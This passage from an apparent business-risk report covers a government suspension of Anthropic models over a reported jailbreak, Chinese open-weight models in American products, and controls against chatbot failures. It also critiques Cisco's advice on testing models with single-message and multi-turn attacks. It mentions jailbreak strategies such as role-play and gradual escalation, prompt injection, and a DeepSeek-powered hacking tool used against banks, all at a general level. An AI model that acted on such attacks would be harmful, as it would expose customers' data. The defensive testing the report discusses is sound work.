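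The government's supporters blame Anthropic for the disruption. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that the company had refused to fix a jailbreak reported by a trusted partner and had put its consumer product ahead of safety. The Hacker News (2026) also cites a Semafor report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Under either account, customers did not cause the suspension and had no way to end it.

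*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes a continuing risk that the government could turn off Anthropic's models when it sees fit. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, treats the order behind the standoff as an escalation in the use of export controls. The order applied to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, so the firm advises customers as well as developers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. Even if the provider could keep serving Americans, a similar order could cut off the other members of an engineering team.

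Companies can prepare a second model from another provider as a precaution, but they need to test it in their own product before they have to rely on it. A replacement chosen in a hurry may be much easier to attack. For example, a company that moved from Fable 5 to Grok 4.5 would have gone from one of the most resistant models in FAR.AI's tests to one of the least resistant.

### Chinese models in American products

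Companies can also avoid a sudden suspension by downloading an open-weight model, because their copy keeps working even if its maker or a government suspends the original service. Many American companies have downloaded Chinese models, mainly because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on the practice after a seven-month investigation of three companies.

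IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what Airbnb and DoorDash told US lawmakers about their use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, a delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

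The committees' evidence only partly supports their comparison of these models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. Congress had to spend $5 billion helping carriers replace that equipment. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The committees also accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China.

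Their findings on hidden models are more worrying for buyers. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. A customer that did not know about the Moonshot model could not have looked up how well it resisted attack, or noticed when somebody published a new jailbreak for it. Buyers would face the same problem if a supplier concealed an American model with weak safeguards.

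The committees' report also describes attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, in which the intruder reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacks are evidence of the danger from models that criminals can download, but not against Airbnb's use of Qwen, because the criminals would have the same tool whatever software Airbnb chose.

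Both committee chairmen are Republicans, and their report is partly a case for developing competing American models. Its 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They also include an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product and where they came from. Such a list would be useful even to buyers who disagree with the rest of the report, and they could start asking suppliers for one without waiting for a law.

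### Matching controls to failures

Companies sometimes buy a filter for a problem that only a contract could solve, or the other way round. The table shows which failures the main controls reduce.

| Control | Failure it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on files and tools | Theft of data or unwanted actions after a prompt injection | Wrong answers, and misuse of any remaining access |
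| Contract terms | Training on company data, long storage and unannounced changes | Break-ins at the provider, court orders and software faults |
| Logging | Attacks that go unnoticed or that nobody can reconstruct | The first successful attack, and another store of private text |
| Outside filters | Offensive or dangerous answers, and some known attacks | New attacks, and harmful actions that look ordinary |
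| Tests of the finished product | Mistakes in the company's own set-up | Attacks that nobody tried, and changes made after the test |

Limits on what data the chatbot can access deserve priority because they still work after a jailbreak succeeds. Ordinary software has to enforce these limits, rather than the system prompt. If a chatbot can open every customer's record and its system prompt tells it to discuss only the caller's, one successful jailbreak could expose them all. The same jailbreak would expose only what the caller can already see if the application fetched just the logged-in customer's record.

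A contract is a company's main protection against the provider's own use of its data. It can cover training and storage, as well as which version of the model the company will get, how much notice it will have of changes to the filters, and what the provider owes it during a suspension. A small company will usually have to accept the standard terms, but it can compare them when choosing a provider. A company that downloads a model without a commercial agreement, as Airbnb and DoorDash did, has no provider to hold to such promises and must manage the model's versions and filters itself.

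Logs help a company spot an attacker's early failed attempts and find out later what the bot told a customer. They would have been the natural evidence in a dispute like Moffatt's. Since they also contain whatever customers type, the company needs to delete them on schedule and restrict who can read them.

An outside filter is most useful for a public bot, but it will also block some innocent customers. In the worked example, a filter that wrongly blocked 1% of innocent conversations would turn away 9,990 customers to prevent some of the 112 or 247 successful attacks. A shop whose bot can only discuss deliveries might sensibly decide against the filter, while a bank whose bot can move money might accept turning those customers away.

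Tests should cover the product as customers will use it, with its system prompt, filters, tools and data in place. Testers need to hold whole conversations as well as send single messages. They also need to ask ordinary questions, because a false promise about a refund may do more damage than a successful jailbreak. The number of attempts limits what a good result can show. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, or about ten successes in the example's 1,000 hostile conversations. An attacker who adapts better than the testers did could succeed more often.

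Of these controls, only a contract for a better alternative does much about staff who use their own accounts. The company can also block the websites on its own network, but not on an employee's phone, and explain which information must never go into a public tool. In the Melbourne study, 56% of AI users had used AI tools at work without knowing whether it was allowed, so telling staff clearly what is allowed would be an easy improvement.

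### Cisco's advice to buyers

Conley and Chang propose three practices for organisations that deploy models. They recommend reporting attack success rates separately for each strategy, such as role-play or gradual escalation, whenever a new version comes out. They suggest holding back a deployment if the model gets more than three percentage points worse on the prompt techniques or subjects where attacks succeed most often. They also recommend manually reviewing any model whose single-message and multi-turn success rates differ by more than 15 points.

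Reporting results by attack strategy is a good idea, since a model with a respectable average can still be weak against one strategy, but it needs larger tests than Cisco's. Cisco's 6,986 multi-turn attacks, spread evenly over 15 models and five strategies, would come to about 93 for each combination. At a success rate of 25%, the margin of error would be nearly nine percentage points either way, so many of the differences a buyer saw would be due to chance.

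The three-point limit has a similar flaw. Conley and Chang chose it because the largest margin of error for any model's overall single-message rate was 2.11 points. But comparing two versions combines two margins of error. If the results were independent, the margin for the difference would be about 2.98 points, so the limit is barely large enough for overall rates. Cisco wants to apply it to individual techniques and subjects, which have far fewer prompts. With 100 prompts and a success rate of 25%, each result would have a margin of about 8.5 points, so a company following the rule could hold back a good update because of noise. Testing both versions with the same prompts would reduce the noise but probably not eliminate it.

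The 15-point rule measures inconsistency rather than danger. It flags eight of Cisco's 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate, but it would pass a model that failed 60% of both tests. Buyers would do better to set a maximum for each rate, based on what their chatbot can do, and to look more closely at models with a large gap between the two.

Cisco would gain if companies took the advice, because it sells AI security products and publishes its own rankings of models. Conley and Chang also suggest that buyers commission independent multi-turn tests, work that security companies do, when a supplier will not disclose its results. But the proposals don't require a Cisco product. The central recommendation, to test conversations as well as single messages, is sound, and a company could follow it with its own staff. Most businesses would need to change the subjects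 tested, since an airline, for example, might care more about fares than about hate speech, which tops Cisco's list of the subjects where models were weakest.

### Legal duties

European data protection law already applies to all three uses if they involve personal data. Under the GDPR, a company that decides why and how to use the data remains responsible when a chatbot provider processes it on the company's behalf. Article 28 requires a contract that binds the provider to the company's instructions, and Article 32 requires security suited to the risk. Article 35 requires the company to assess the possible effects on people before any processing that is likely to put them at high risk. If an employee pastes customer records into a personal account, the company has no Article 28 contract with the provider and may have to report the episode as a breach.

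The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on what the chatbot does. Article 50 requires providers of systems that deal directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. The Act's original 2024 text applied this rule from August 2, 2026. The Act can treat a retailer as a provider, rather than just a user, if it puts its own name on a bot built with somebody else's model.

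Most customer-service bots and office assistants fall outside the Act's high-risk category, but assistants that rank job applicants or evaluate people for loans generally fall within it. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack. Article 26 requires companies using them to assign competent people to oversee them and to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Conley and Chang give December 2027 as the date for the high-risk rules. The 2024 text set August 2026 for most of these uses, so older legal guidance may give the wrong date, and companies should check the current official text.

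Conley and Chang point out that the high-risk rules do not specify whether testers must use single messages or whole conversations. Until more detailed standards settle this, a company might satisfy a checklist by testing only single messages and miss the weakness that Cisco found in GPT-5.4.

American companies have fewer general duties of this kind. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which calls for adversarial testing, is voluntary. The House committees' proposals are not law either, but a federal contractor using a Chinese model has reason to find out now how long replacing it would take.
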